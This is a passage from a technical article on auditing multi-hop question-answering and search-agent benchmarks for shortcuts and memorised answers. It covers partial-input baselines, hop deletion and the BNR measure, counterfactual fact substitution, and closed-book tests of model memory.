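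Newer benchmarks include questions for the intermediate hops. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) does this in a set of 1,305 items for search agents. On chains where each hop depends on the last, GPT-5's exact-match score fell from 48.4% with two hops to 22.6% with four. On the four-hop chains, GPT-5 took an average of 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1, also a 2025 model, averaged only 2.8 steps when it was wrong. Both agents score poorly on long chains, but their step counts suggest that GPT-5 tends to wander and DeepSeek-R1 tends to stop early.

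*Omanic* (Gu, Tong et al., 2026) presents OmanicBench, a set of 967 four-hop questions with an answer for every hop. One question asks which party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The number is how many three-member committees can be formed from seven people. The solver has to find Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then 35, then Fine Gael.

Even when models answered all four sub-questions correctly, they got the full question right only about 60% of the time if they had to answer immediately. Writing out their reasoning first added 21.9 points, but it added nothing when they had three of the sub-questions wrong. Knowing the facts and combining them are separate abilities, so passing every sub-question doesn't show that a model can answer the full question.

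The *Candida* item also shows why the answer options need a separate check. The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, which together point to Ireland. A solver that sees them can skip identifying Shaw and his citizenship and go straight to the arithmetic. Checking the sub-questions would not reveal this shortcut.

### What a strong baseline leaves open

A high score from one hop's evidence shows that a solver could skip a hop, but not that a given model did. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, and one that saw both was right 91% of the time.

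They then took examples from this task and a related one that simple models could solve from surface cues, and edited the context so that the correct label changed. For instance, moving a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara made it true that she was riding in a desert. A model relying on the unchanged sentence would have given the same answer as before. Across 600 such edits, the full models scored between 75% and 90% on seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% on the other. The models mostly used the context, although they could have ignored it.

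Models can also differ in whether they use the same cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a judge model reads the record of a failed agent run and names the faulty step. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found every fault, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found 58.8%.

Judges had another shortcut for finding the faulty step in these runs, because the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped there. When Xu and Gao added further reasoning after that step, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Only the judges they had trained on the benchmark's own labels depended heavily on the shortcut, losing between 31 and 99 points after scoring almost perfectly on the original runs.

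### Comparing the two solvers item by item

Overall scores hide which questions each solver gets right. Suppose a full model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a single-hop baseline answers 60:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Full model wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The full model got 80 questions right and the baseline got 60. The difference of 20 is the 28 questions that only the full model got right minus the 8 that only the baseline got right, so it doesn't measure how many answers required combining evidence. The 52 questions that both got right don't show whether the full model combined evidence or took a shortcut. The 28 are the best candidates for real multi-hop answers, although some could come from memory or from a shortcut that wasn't available to the baseline. On the 8 that only the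 baseline got right, either the baseline guessed luckily or the full model missed a shortcut.

Xu and Gao recommend reporting residual accuracy, which is the full model's accuracy on the questions that the baseline missed. Here it is 28 out of 40, or 70%. In one of their benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the current turn each found the fault in 82 of 163 runs, but only 36 of those runs were the same. GPT-4.1 found the fault in 46 runs that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 56.8%, so it was clearly doing something that the classifier could not.

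### What a weak baseline leaves open

A low baseline score may mean only that the baseline is a weak model. When Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with passages especially likely to mislead their baseline, its score fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they retrained it on distractors of the same kind, its score recovered to 60.10, so most of the drop had come from unfamiliar distractors rather than from any new need to combine passages.

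The search method can also lower a baseline's score. When the baseline retrieved 500 passages from all of Wikipedia, it scored 39.12 F1. Adding the two passages the question's writer had used raised this to 53.12. The keyword search had missed the bonobo article, for example, because the question about the nature reserve never mentions bonobos. This is some evidence that an agent needs the first hop to find the page, but only when it searches by keyword. A better prompt might also raise a baseline's score, which is why Balepur and colleagues treat their choices-only scores as a lower bound. An auditor should therefore try the strongest solver available, with several prompts, before reporting that a benchmark has passed.

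Even a perfect baseline can miss shortcuts that depend on input it isn't given. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial dataset based on the same two-sentence task that Srikanth and Rudinger later used. They put one code word in each sentence so that the two words together gave away the label, but neither did alone. A model given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding either.

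A milder version appears in real data. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the questions it had missed. In one case the noun was "camera", and the model correctly judged that the boy in the picture was not crying. In the training examples, people who face cameras tend to be smiling.

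The multi-hop equivalent is disconnected reasoning, in which a solver uses a cue from each of two passages separately. A baseline that reads one passage at a time can miss this shortcut, so detecting it requires a different experiment.

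## Deleting or changing the evidence for one hop at a time

In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues designed an experiment to detect disconnected reasoning and named it DiRe. An auditor takes a model that normally reads all the passages, hides part of the supporting evidence, and checks whether the model's output is still correct. Later tests delete or falsify the evidence for one hop. These tests measure how a particular model behaves, whereas a single-hop baseline shows only that some solver could have skipped a hop.

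### The DiRe test

Let C be all the passages supplied with a question and F the supporting facts among them. The auditor splits F into two nonempty parts, F₁ and F₂, and asks the model the question twice, once with F₂ removed from C and once with F₁ removed. The distractors stay in place both times.

A mechanical rule then combines the two outputs. If the task is to answer the question, it takes the answer the model was more confident in. If the task is to identify the supporting facts, it merges the two lists. If the result is correct, the question meets the DiRe condition, because the model never saw both parts together and so couldn't have used one to interpret the other.

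The model that answered "India" in the cold war question meets this condition. It can pick out either passage while the other is hidden, because it never compares the years.

Three supporting facts can be split into two groups in three ways, and n facts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. Trivedi and colleagues try every split and count the question as vulnerable if any of them works. A model might link two of the facts properly but find the third without using the other two, and only the split that isolates the third fact would reveal this.

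For each question, they take the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on the split version. The average of these lower scores is the part of the model's performance that disconnected reasoning can account for, and they credit the rest to connecting facts. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA answers, but only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A simpler, older network scored 60.2 and got about as many points from connecting facts. When the models also had to name the supporting passages, XLNet beat the older network by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from connecting facts. Most of the apparent progress was therefore in disconnected reasoning.

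Asking solvers to identify their evidence was a poor safeguard against shortcuts. After training on the split questions, XLNet scored 91.2 F1 at naming the supporting passages without ever seeing them all together. To check the method, Trivedi and colleagues also tested a version of XLNet that read only one passage at a time. It scored almost the same on the original and split questions, as it should if the test works.

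A model that connects facts should also detect when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, in which a model gets credit for an answer only if it also identifies which versions of the question lack a supporting fact. This test lowered the most XLNet could score through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 F1 to 40.7.

### Deleting one hop and computing BNR

DiRe gives one result for the whole question, so it doesn't show which hops the model could skip. Tao and colleagues instead delete the evidence for each hop in turn and record the effect.

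The auditor has to decide how much text counts as the evidence for a hop. In MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues removed one supporting paragraph at a time. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they removed only the supporting sentences from one article. Removing a paragraph can take out other useful facts, which makes the hop look more necessary than it is. If only a sentence is removed, the rest of the paragraph may still imply the same fact, so the hop looks less necessary than it is. Results obtained by removing different amounts of text are therefore only roughly comparable.

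The agent then answers each question with the full evidence, with the evidence for one hop deleted at a time, and with a matched control for each deletion. For MuSiQue, each control removed background text from outside the supporting paragraphs, in an amount within five tokens or 5% of the real deletion, whichever was larger. Everything else should stay the same, including the question's wording, the instructions and the grader.

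A model that lacks a fact can either decline or guess, and its instructions can affect which it does. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) argues that a model with only one of two required facts should usually abstain. Tao and colleagues told their models to answer from the passages and output only the answer, with no explicit option to say that the evidence was insufficient. Such an option would probably have raised BNR, since an abstention counts as a failure to recover the answer.

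To write BNR as a formula, let I⁺ be the set of items that the model answered correctly with full evidence, and Hᵢ the set of hops in item i. Let Dᵢₕ be 1 if the model is still correct after losing the evidence for hop h, and 0 otherwise. Then

BNR = (1/|I⁺|) Σ_{i ∈ I⁺} [(1/|Hᵢ|) Σ_{h ∈ Hᵢ} (1 − Dᵢₕ)].

The inner sum gives the share of an item's hops that the model needed, and the outer sum averages this share over the items. Here are five invented items:

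| Item | Full evidence | Hop 1 deleted | Hop 2 deleted | Hop 3 deleted | Share of hops needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Wrong | – | 1/2 |
| B | Right | Right | Right | – | 0 |
| C | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| D | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| E | Wrong | Right | Wrong | – | Not counted |

BNR is (1/2 + 0 + 2/3 + 1)/4, or about 54%. Pooling the ten deletions from items A to D would give 60%, because the three-hop items would count for more. On item A, the model needed the last hop but not the one before it, which is the pattern a single-hop shortcut leaves. On item B, the model needed neither passage, so it may have known the answer already.

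### Why a drop in accuracy is a different measure

In the example, the model gets 80% of the items right with full evidence. After a deletion, it gets 47% right, averaging first within each item and then across items. Accuracy has fallen by 33 points, much less than the BNR of 54%. The two are related by

fall in accuracy = A × BNR − (1 − A) × G,

where A is accuracy with full evidence and G is the average share of deletions that turn a wrong answer into a right one. For the five items, this is 0.8 × 0.542 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.333.

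The fall in accuracy is smaller partly because questions the model already answered wrongly can't add to it. In Tao and colleagues' audit, deleting a hop lowered accuracy by 22.0 points on MuSiQue and 27.5 points on a harder dataset, FalseCoTQA. BNR differed more, at 27.4% on MuSiQue and 43.5% on FalseCoTQA, where the models had answered far fewer questions correctly before the deletion.

Deletions can also turn wrong answers into right ones, as in item E. Tao and colleagues saw this when they deleted random stretches of text from LongBench v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Each stretch was 20% of the input. In a given trial, between 8.0% and 12.8% of the correct answers became wrong, depending on the model, but enough wrong answers became right to offset 3.7 to 6.7 points of the loss.

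### What the audit of existing benchmarks found

Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 from each of four other datasets. Two of these, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors, add complete but false chains of evidence to existing questions. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent:

| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full evidence | Accuracy, matched control | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
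|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On the three standard benchmarks, the controls barely changed accuracy, so the losses came from missing evidence and not from shorter inputs. The models' BNRs were also within five points of each other on each of these benchmarks. On FalseCoTQA, however, the control lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by about seven points, so some of the dependence measured there may be a general sensitivity to deletion.

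Skipping early hops can't fully explain the low MuSiQue result. The 790 questions include 430 with two hops, 244 with three and 116 with four. If the models always needed only the last hop's passage, which normally contains the answer, BNR would be about 41%, assuming that the correctly answered questions had the same mix of lengths. It was actually 27.4%, so the models must often have given the right answer without the last passage.

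A solver that reads one passage at a time can't do that unless another passage happens to contain the answer. Memory is the most likely explanation, since the questions come from Wikipedia and the models are recent. If so, the most common shortcut on these benchmarks has changed since 2019, when the tested models mostly had to find the answer in a passage.

BNR was lower still on FRAMES, a set of questions that draw on linked Wikipedia articles. Tao and colleagues selected 81 of them and averaged three trials. The models answered 97.5% to 98.8% correctly, with BNRs of 6.6% to 8.1%. FRAMES doesn't come with annotated hops, so a language model proposed the chains and quoted the evidence for each hop. The deletions removed those quotations and other text that mentioned both ends of the hop, but left most of each article. The low BNR may therefore be partly due to facts that remained in the articles,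 or to hops that the questions never needed.

Average BNR rose to 94.4% when Tao and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue questions with invented entities and competing chains, so the method does not always produce a low BNR.

### Changing the fact instead of deleting it

A wrong answer after a deletion is hard to interpret because the model may have needed the missing fact, or the gap may have confused it. Counterfactual substitution is more informative because the auditor knows in advance which new answer a model will give if it uses the hop.

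For the question about who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*, the auditor supplies passages about two companies. One is Summit Entertainment, founded by Bernd Eichinger, and the other is Calder Films, an invented firm with an invented founder, Ruth Amsel. The test has two versions, which differ only in whether the film's passage names Summit or Calder as the distributor.

A model that follows the link from film to company should answer Eichinger in the original version and Amsel in the changed one. If it answers Eichinger both times, it is ignoring the link, perhaps because it remembers the film. Any third answer shows that the change disrupted the model, but not that the model used the new fact. Because both founders appear in both versions, a model can't get both answers right just by looking for someone who founded a company.

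Substitution also helps to explain why an answer stayed the same after deletion. A model that reads the film's passage when it is there and relies on memory when it isn't would keep its answer after the deletion but switch to Amsel after the substitution. A model that always answers from memory would still answer Eichinger after either change.

A program can make these edits when the facts are simple. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) uses logic puzzles made of sentences such as "Every u is a v", in which the solver must decide which of two categories something belongs to. The program rewrites one sentence so that the correct category flips, and leaves the question, the two options and the rest of the puzzle unchanged. It accepts an edit only if the original answer depended on the sentence it rewrote. Of the 405 pairs of original and edited puzzles it produced, 335 changed the last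 hop. In an audit for shortcuts, a solver that skips straight to the last hop would pass most of these tests, so an auditor should edit earlier hops as often as the last one.

Natural passages need more care. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, notes that clumsy substitutions make text look implausible to a model, whereas models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. If an article calls Calder the distributor in one sentence and Summit in the next, a model may reasonably disregard the edit. Prior knowledge can also mislead the model that grades the answers, so *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) instructs it to treat the altered answer as authoritative and not to correct it with real-world facts.

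### Counterfactual benchmarks

Some benchmarks replace many facts at once. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then paraphrased the text by translating it into Chinese and back. For each passage, GPT-4 wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question, with a sub-question for every hop, and people checked the results. This gave 900 counterfactual questions. For comparison, the team drew 900 factual questions in equal numbers from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

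GPT-4's answers exactly matched the accepted ones on 69.9% of HotpotQA questions, 59.7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 57.3% of MuSiQue questions. On the counterfactual questions, it scored 53.1% with two hops, 44.5% with three and 42.3% with four. OpenAI's o1-preview scored higher throughout but also dropped, from 72.2% on HotpotQA to 59.4% on the two-hop counterfactual questions.

The sub-questions show whether the right answers came with a correct chain. On the two-hop set, GPT-4 got both sub-questions and the final answer right 36.3% of the time. It got the final answer right despite getting a sub-question wrong 8.0% of the time, which is about 18% of all its right answers. For GPT-3.5, that share was 57%. The models probably didn't recall these answers from memory, because the passages were made up. They were probably guessing or using cues in the text. Some of the wrong sub-answers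 may also have been correct but worded differently from the answer key.

The factual and counterfactual sets contain different questions, so the new questions may be harder. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) say in *MemoReason* that this could account for the whole gap. A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues supports their concern. It used two-hop questions on another 300 HotpotQA passages, before and after rewriting. GPT-4's score fell from 71.35% to 65.62% when the key phrases changed and to 63.49% after paraphrasing. This drop of about eight points is roughly half the gap between HotpotQA and the two-hop counterfactual set.

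MemoReason compares models' performance on 100 Wikipedia passages, each with 12 questions, and on ten fictitious versions of every passage. The replacement facts follow rules that keep events in order and numbers consistent, so each question requires the same reasoning in every version. All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions, losing 6.5 to 8.1 points on the reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Yet when a model got one of these questions wrong, it gave the original, real answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar facts seem to help models in some way other than letting them recall the final answer.

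When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced rose to about half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Evidently, a mixture of real and invented facts can be harder than pure fiction. Changing one hop in a familiar passage creates such a mixture, so some failures may come from the conflict between real and invented facts rather than an inability to follow the hop.

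*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) keeps the original MuSiQue questions but replaces the answer to every hop with an invented one and rewrites the passages to match. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell from 59.08% to 50.86%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 34.96% to 24.77%. Without any passages, both scored zero, as expected when the accepted answers are invented. A language model wrote the new passages, and Yun and colleagues warn that its style could give solvers an unintended cue.

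Replacing the whole chain shows that a model took the answer from the passages, but not that it used every hop. A model that skips to the last passage will still find the new answer there. *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) partly addresses this by asking about each invented chain in both directions, so that each end supplies the answer to one of the questions. Testing whether a model used a particular hop still requires changing that hop alone.

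### Objections to deletion and substitution

Deletion can make text unnatural. If an article loses the sentence that introduces someone, a later "he" may refer to nobody. Trivedi and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning their models on 1% or 5% of the split questions to adapt them to the gaps, and the results hardly changed. Matched controls also help, although losing background text is less jarring than losing the passage about the question's main subject. Unnatural text would make models fail more often, which would raise BNR. It therefore can't explain the low BNRs on the standard benchmarks, but it could inflate high ones.

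Copies of the deleted fact lower BNR. *IRB* (2026) observes that when models answer correctly without the intended documents, another document may contain the answer or provide enough context to deduce or recall it. For example, HotpotQA has a question about whether Greg Costikyan and John Dolmayan had the same profession. Deleting the passage about Dolmayan doesn't remove the fact that he is a drummer, because a distractor about his band lists him on drums.

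Trivedi and colleagues found such a substitute in only 2 of 115 cases (1.7%) and conclude that they are very rare. But each case involved only one of a question's eight distractors. If each distractor has a 1.7% chance of duplicating a supporting fact, about 13% of questions would contain at least one duplicate. That could distort the results for individual questions, but it is far too few to explain why five out of six deletions on HotpotQA left the answer intact. An auditor can search the remaining text for the fact and delete every copy. This is impossible on the open web, and even with a fixed collection it requires control over everything the agent's search tool returns.

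Models can also supply the missing fact from memory. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the supplied text was insufficient, and attributes most of this to memory. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalizes a model that remembers one fact and properly connects it to another. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test reading or combining facts from any source. BNR can't show whether a model used memory, so an auditor needs to test the model's memory directly.

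A model might also fail after a deletion because the leftover passages distracted it from an answer it had memorized, which would make the deleted hop look more necessary than it was. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites evidence that putting an irrelevant passage before a question made models disregard a memorized answer in more than 60% of cases.

The hardest objection to answer is that none of these tests measures the model's internal computation. If a model gives the same answer after the evidence for a hop is deleted, its original correct answer is weak evidence that it took the hop, but it may still have taken the hop when the evidence was present.

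A model's reaction to an edit can also mislead. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, chains of two to six lookups among made-up words and had it write down each step. When they changed the word at one written step and let the model continue, it reached the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. When they instead left the text unchanged and copied in internal activations from a run where that step had produced a different word, the model reached the predicted answer only 76.9% of the time.

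On matched items, editing the text overstated the step's influence by 11.4 points. The gap was widest on two-hop chains, at 20.2 points, and narrowed to 6.6 on six-hop chains. The model may sometimes have reread the altered text and worked from it, even though it had reached its original answer another way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the model's own reasoning rather than the supplied evidence, and they tested only small models, so the gap may be a different size in other settings. But the same caution applies to substituting passages, which shows that the answer responds to the evidence but not how the model computed it. Showing that the answer responds to the evidence is usually enough for a benchmark.

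### How many questions and runs to use

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, whatever evidence it has. With one run per condition, questions like this would produce a BNR of about 20%, although none of their hops matter. In the control condition, 20% of correct answers would also become wrong, which would reveal the problem. On MuSiQue, 2% to 3% of correct answers became wrong in the control condition, compared with 24% to 27% after real deletions. The difference of 21 to 23 points is a better estimate of the effect of the missing evidence.

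Repeating each condition at least three times shows how much the results vary. Across three trials on FRAMES, Gemini's BNR was 5.2%, 7.6% and 7.1%. Tao and colleagues calculated BNR for each trial and then averaged the values. Picking the best trial, or running the full condition more often than the deletions, would bias the result.

The precision of BNR depends on how many questions the model answered correctly with full evidence. With n such questions, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about 1/√n either side of the estimate, which is 10 points for 100 questions and 5 points for 400. A model that gets 60% of questions right must be tested on about 670 to get 400 right. By the 1/√n rule, each model's BNR on HotpotQA is accurate to within about 6 points. The audit's results therefore don't show whether HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA has the higher BNR, but the gap between HotpotQA and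 MuSiQue is probably real.

Bootstrapping usually gives a tighter interval. The auditor resamples the original questions with replacement, recalculates BNR, and repeats this thousands of times. Each sampled question must keep all of its deletions and trials, because results from the same question are not independent. Tao and colleagues used 10,000 samples. Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole documents because each document supplied 12 questions.

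An audit of 300 two-hop questions needs one full run, two deletions and two controls per question, so three trials take 4,500 runs for each model. Removing faulty questions first is therefore worthwhile. Tao and colleagues found seven faulty questions in a sample of 80 from MuSiQue, including one that asked which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. After a deletion, a model could switch from one correct county to another, and the grader would wrongly record the hop as necessary.

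BNR counts only the questions that a model got right, and these may differ between two versions of a benchmark. Comparisons between versions should therefore also include BNR calculated on the questions that each model got right in both, as Tao and colleagues did. An auditor should also report results by hop position, because a BNR of 50% on two-hop questions could mean that the model always skips the first hop, or that it needs both hops on half of the questions and neither on the rest.

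## Ruling out memory and leaked answers

If a model still answers correctly after an auditor removes the evidence for a hop, the auditor needs to find out where the answer came from. The model may have learned it in training, or an agent may have found it online during the test. An answer posted online can also end up in the training data of later models.

### Memory changes with each model

A newer model may be able to answer a question without searching even if its predecessor had to search. *LiveBrowseComp* tested several models on BrowseComp questions with all tools removed and four attempts at each question. Kimi-K2.5 answered 19.7% of them correctly at least once, and the newer Kimi-K2.6 answered 25.5%. GLM 5.0 and GLM 5.1 scored 21.3% and 23.3%. The newer versions may have been better at guessing rather than more knowledgeable, but either way they had to search for fewer answers.

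Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. With no tools and no extended reasoning, the model scored 24.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 86.9% when it could search. Anthropic reports that some of the benchmark's answers have leaked online and probably entered the training data, despite efforts to keep them out.

A benchmark's developers can't establish once and for all that its questions require search. Even if they discarded every question that a 2024 model could answer from memory, a 2026 model might well be able to answer some of the rest the same way. An auditor has to repeat the closed-book test for each model whose score they want to interpret.

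### Running a closed-book test

The test is simple, but small differences between the two conditions can distort it:

1. Keep the question, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the answer format and the grader from the run with tools.
2. Remove every tool, including any code interpreter that can reach the internet, and change only the instructions that mention tools.
3. Give the same instruction in both conditions about whether to guess when unsure.
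4. Compare the results question by question as well as overall.

The instruction about guessing matters because a model that guesses more often will get more questions right without knowing more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

Allowing several attempts can also raise closed-book scores through lucky guesses. LiveBrowseComp's main closed-book measure is pass@4, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one of four attempts. A model with a 10% chance of guessing an answer on each attempt has about a 34% chance of getting it right at least once in four independent attempts. Average accuracy over the four attempts, or avg@4, is less inflated by lucky guesses.

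A model can answer a question correctly closed-book, meaning without tools, even if it has not memorized the benchmark. In some long closed-book transcripts, Mythos Preview worked through the possibilities using what it knew. When Anthropic counted only transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens, the score fell from 24.0% to 15.1%, and Anthropic considers the lower figure a better upper bound on memorization. An agent may also search properly for an answer it could have given without tools, so a correct closed-book answer does not show that the agent relied on memory when it had tools.

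A wrong closed-book answer is also ambiguous, because a model may remember only part of the chain. A model that knows Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land* but not who founded Summit will fail the closed-book test, yet with a search engine it can skip the first hop and look up the founder. An auditor can catch this by asking about each hop separately with the tools removed.

### How far memory goes on existing search benchmarks

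*LiveBrowseComp* tested six models closed-book on four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA (general tasks for assistants with tools), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with Kimi-K2.6 scoring highest on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp.

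These scores don't all point to a flaw. Humanity's Last Exam is meant to test expert knowledge, so Seed 2.0's score of 50.2% without tools is unsurprising, as is its gain of only 8.0 points with them. A high closed-book score is a bigger problem for BrowseComp, because it is meant to measure browsing.

Two models with similar final scores can depend on memory to very different degrees. On BrowseComp, tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score from 44.5% to 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 20.4% to 69.8%. If each model with tools still solved every question it had answered from memory, MiniMax solved 51% of its remaining questions and DeepSeek solved 62%, so DeepSeek was the better searcher by this measure despite its lower final score.

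The team then tested what happens when search can't help. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, and removed every document that supported the correct answer. The irrelevant documents stayed, and so did the "hard negatives", which are distractors that look useful. The agents could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer. The table gives pass@4 in percent:

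| Model | No tools | Search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a search engine that held no supporting evidence than with no search engine. The team thinks agents guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it, so they go wrong when they find no confirmation. The team calls this Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence.

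They also traced where the key information in each query first appeared, this time with the supporting documents available. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The first figure probably overstates how many queries began as guesses from memory, because it also counts sound inferences. If an agent works out a year from two retrieved dates and then searches for that year, the year still first appears in its reasoning.

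### Other explanations for the reversal

The team does not state that both columns in the table used the same questions. The searches used BrowseComp-Plus, but the team attributes MiniMax's closed-book score of 44.5% to BrowseComp in one place and treats it as a BrowseComp-Plus score in another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's closed-book score is 22.5% in the comparison but 20.4% in the discussion of BrowseComp. Using different questions could plausibly shift the results by a few points, but it probably can't explain the whole reversal, since every model lost at least 13.9 points.

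The difference in instructions is a more serious problem. The closed-book prompt instructed models to make their best guess when uncertain and to commit to it. The default search prompt instructed them to cross-check information from credible sources, avoid unsupported speculation and answer once they had collected enough information. An agent that followed both prompts would offer a guess in the closed-book condition but might withhold the same guess when it could search.

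The hard negatives could also have misled the agents. The experiment removed good evidence but left in documents that resemble it, so an agent with the right answer in mind could have found what looked like better support for a wrong one. Agents might also have lost track of their original guess during long searches. Those that ran out of steps or space had to answer from "all the information" they had gathered, which encouraged them to rely on the documents rather than memory.

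The reversal is therefore weak evidence for the team's diagnosis. If the agents had answered from memory regardless of what they found, their scores would have stayed near the closed-book level. Their scores fell, so their final answers depended on the documents, but that is true both of an agent that discovers answers and of one that confirms guesses. Many users would also want a research assistant to drop an answer it couldn't support. The closed-book scores are better evidence that memory matters, because they don't depend on how an agent reacts to misleading documents.

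An auditor could separate these explanations by testing the agent on the same questions under two more conditions, allowing it to guess in both. The search tool would return only irrelevant documents in the first condition, and both irrelevant documents and hard negatives in the second. For each question the model had answered correctly without tools, the auditor would then check whether the agent thought of the right answer and abandoned it.

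### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions, written to prevent models from answering from memory. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. These facts come from databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. The team excluded widely reported events, because a model can learn about them soon after they happen, and facts that were likely to change, such as a film's total earnings.

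Without tools, all 11 models the team tested scored below 2%. With tools, their avg@4 ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, whereas the same models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The team reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, which is accurate for nine of the models. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost 23.1 points, and DeepSeek v3.2, which lost 13.8. The average loss was about 29 points.

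Harder questions could also have caused the drop, so the team had people attempt both benchmarks using web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the new questions are not much harder for people. They could still be harder for agents, because all the models used the same search service, which may index new and obscure pages poorly. Some of the drop may therefore be due to poor search results rather than the models being unable to answer from memory.

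The rankings changed less than the scores. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the new benchmark, but the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was still 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With only 11 models, that difference could easily be due to chance. These numbers don't fully support the team's conclusion that the old rankings no longer reliably predict performance.

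Recent facts also don't guarantee that an agent needs every hop. One question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and leads to an older flaw of the same type in an email marketing tool. It asks for the year of the older flaw (2020), but it also mentions that attackers could exploit that flaw through two PHP files with very similar names. If that clue is enough to find the tool, an agent can skip the 2026 flaw. The reviewers checked whether older pages could replace the recent evidence, but that doesn't show whether the solver needs the recent clue at all. An auditor should still look for identifying subsets in questions like this one.

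### Combining remembered facts without a shortcut

A correct closed-book answer can come from a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of completing a sentence about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. Or it could associate her name with the United States because the two often appeared together in its training data.

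Their dataset, SOCRATES, is designed to remove the second possibility. It tests whether models can combine two remembered facts "latently", meaning without writing down the intermediate one. The filtering works as follows:

1. Choose pairs of well-known facts from Wikidata, a public database, whose combination people rarely write about. Drop pairs in which the first name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the country, or in which a more direct relation leads to the same answer, as Johansson's country of birth does.
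2. Turn the pairs into incomplete sentences for a model to finish, which gives about 100,000 test cases.
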